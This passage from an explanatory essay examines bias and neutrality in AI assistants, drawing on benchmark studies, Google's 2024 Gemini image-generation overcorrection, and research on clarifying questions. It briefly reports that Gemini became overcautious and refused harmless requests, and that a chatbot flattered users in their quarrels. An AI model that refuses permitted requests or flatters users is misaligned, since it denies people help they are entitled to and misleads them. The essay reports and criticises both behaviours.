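| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, and someone has to decide what is reasonable |
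| Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | It can't adapt to the user, and everyone may get the same slant |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's views | It may reinforce them |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
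| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among assistants with different leanings | Contradictory answers can confuse people |

Reflective neutrality is the hardest kind to defend because it closely resembles the flattery described earlier. It gives users the slant they are least likely to call biased.

Presenting several views can also be a mistake. Fisher and colleagues wanted direct answers to questions based on the UN's declaration of human rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, gave several viewpoints on 68.8 percent of them. This result also depends on a baseline, because the researchers chose the desired response.

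Fisher and colleagues' argument that neutrality is impossible establishes less than their title suggests. Even if no answer is neutral by everyone's standard, some answers are more slanted than others, so it makes sense to approximate neutrality. They acknowledge the view that a limited kind of neutrality is possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance. They also note that some users prefer assistants with opinions and that American companies have free-speech rights.

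Stray and colleagues offer a practical alternative, maximum equal approval, which researchers can measure without first finding a neutral point. Their balanced answers lost less than 10 percent of approval, on average, compared with answers that took the reader's side. They want only enough assistants to be neutral that people on opposing sides have sources they both trust.

### When equal treatment is the mistake

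Different advice for different groups is sometimes correct, although paired tests usually count any difference as a warning sign. American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religion, so a shop that bans headwear can refuse an employee's baseball cap more easily than a hijab, and an assistant that gave the same advice about both would be wrong.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 tests of bias in language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They then wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored almost perfectly on two popular bias tests, but seldom scored above 75 percent on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them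 worse at recognising differences. For example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation might then say that neither sex was.

Some of these questions concern facts or law, while others depend on values. One set contains questions about whether to recruit more Black or White Americans into a job, and its answer key marks "Black Americans" as correct where they are under-represented. An opponent of affirmative action would reject that answer key. Wang and colleagues recognise this and suggest users choose the sets whose values they accept.

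Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked models to decide, before answering, whether group membership mattered. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the affirmative-action questions, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

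| Instruction | Correct when groups should differ | Correct when they should not | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 44.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer again, in most versions without bias | 24.8% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| First decide whether the group matters | 89.7% | 14.0% | 51.9% |

Both instructions made the model more one-sided. It mostly treated the groups alike when asked to reconsider, and almost always distinguished between them when using the two-step method. But the two-step method raised overall accuracy on these questions for two other large models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, so the problem isn't universal.

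The scores also depend heavily on question format. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, questions from the same collection in 22 formats. The formats differed only in how the answer options looked and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. In a typical case, format explained 90 percent of the variation in a model's difference-awareness score. The rest was chance variation between repeated runs, so the 90 percent doesn't show that format matters more than the choice of model. But the models' rankings changed so much between formats that a single test can't reliably show which model is best.

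### Google's overcorrection

Google made a similar mistake with pictures in February 2024. About three weeks after adding an image generator to its Gemini app, it suspended the generation of pictures of people because some were inaccurate or offensive. Google's senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained the mistake in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

Google had tuned the app to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for pictures of football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning failed to account for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range, such as those for a specific kind of person or a historical setting. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

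The original aim was reasonable, but it was a mistake to apply it to requests that had already settled the question. A prompt for German soldiers in 1943 doesn't mention race, but a reader can infer a lot about it from the date and place. In his account, Raghavan doesn't explain how the company tested the feature or why its reviewers missed the problem.

Other image generators had the same weakness. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested two of them on 756 groups of people from historical events. DALL·E 3's accuracy in showing which racial groups had taken part fell from 65 percent to about 56 percent when the prompt asked for diversity. It rose to about 69 percent when the researchers added instructions based on relevant facts from Wikipedia. The exact figures are uncertain because a classifier judged race from the generated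 faces. Still, a correction evidently works better when it takes the context into account.

### Five possible responses

The simplest response is to keep the default, which is reasonable when a wrong guess does little harm and is easy to spot. But people the default doesn't suit have to keep correcting the assistant.

An assistant can state its default in a few words, such as "assuming you're in the United States", but most of the American answers described earlier didn't. The Model Spec recommends stating assumptions on minor points, so that the user can correct them without answering a question. An assistant can't state every default, though, because even a picture of a nurse involves an age, a build, a uniform and a country. Developers can also publish defaults separately. *GLEaN* (2026) blends more than 1,000 pictures generated from one prompt, such as "a nurse", into a single portrait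 that shows the public what the model usually draws.

Asking the user gets better information, but assistants have rarely done it unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models on questions such as when a television series starts, which depends on the country. Most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, though many also called clear questions ambiguous. When they had to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous ones. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models told to ask either did so for every request or asked questions too vague to help, and proposed training them in when and how to ask.

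Questions also affect how carefully people check the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Some answers broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences.

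| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more willing to accept any answer. In signal detection terms, their threshold for objecting rose from about 0 to 0.4, while their sensitivity hardly changed. This was partly justified, because the answers fitted their preferences better. But they accepted 60 percent of the faulty answers when the fault concerned a topic they had been asked about, and 43 percent when it concerned something else. So asking users which country they live in might make them less likely to check whether the assistant's answer is right for that country.

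Varying the default works when many outputs matter more than any single one, as with pictures of nurses. It makes no sense for emergency numbers, where each answer has to be right. Variety within one picture doesn't guarantee variety between pictures. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found that GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 produced more variety among the people in pictures of software teams than across pictures of single engineers. A reviewer who looked only at the teams would have missed much of the skew. Sometimes an assistant can give every version at once. Wang and colleagues cite Google Translate, which offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender.

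Finally, the user can set the default. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that lets people choose equal shares, real-world statistics or their own target for a set of pictures. For targets defined by skin tone, it then measures how far the pictures miss:

error = Σ(*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)²

Here *pᵢ* is a group's share of the pictures and *qᵢ* is its share of the target. For the 100 nurses, the error is 0 against the workforce and 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 against equal shares. The system makes the choice of baseline explicit, but it doesn't prevent a user from choosing a biased target. It also has its own default, using equal shares of six skin types when it can't find reliable statistics. People who don't realise they have a choice will probably get whatever the designer chose.

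### Who pays, and could they tell?

A reviewer can examine a default by asking whom it disadvantages and whether those people could tell that the assistant had applied it. If it disadvantages hardly anyone, as with "yen", the assistant can keep it. If people are worse off but can easily see why, stating the assumption or offering a setting may be enough. The fault in Gemini's historical pictures was visible in this way, and users' complaints helped Google find it.

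The most serious faults harm people without their knowledge. In earlier examples, these people include the female co-founder with the less ambitious draft email and those on the other side of quarrels that users took to a flattering chatbot. A default that does this can be a fault even if most users are happy with it.

Whether a default is a fault can depend on the reader. A lifelong resident of Madrid will recognise "911" as wrong, but someone who has just moved there from Mexico may not, and is more likely to need the number. The reviewer should therefore show the assistant's answer to people like the newcomer, without warning them about the default, and see whether they question it.
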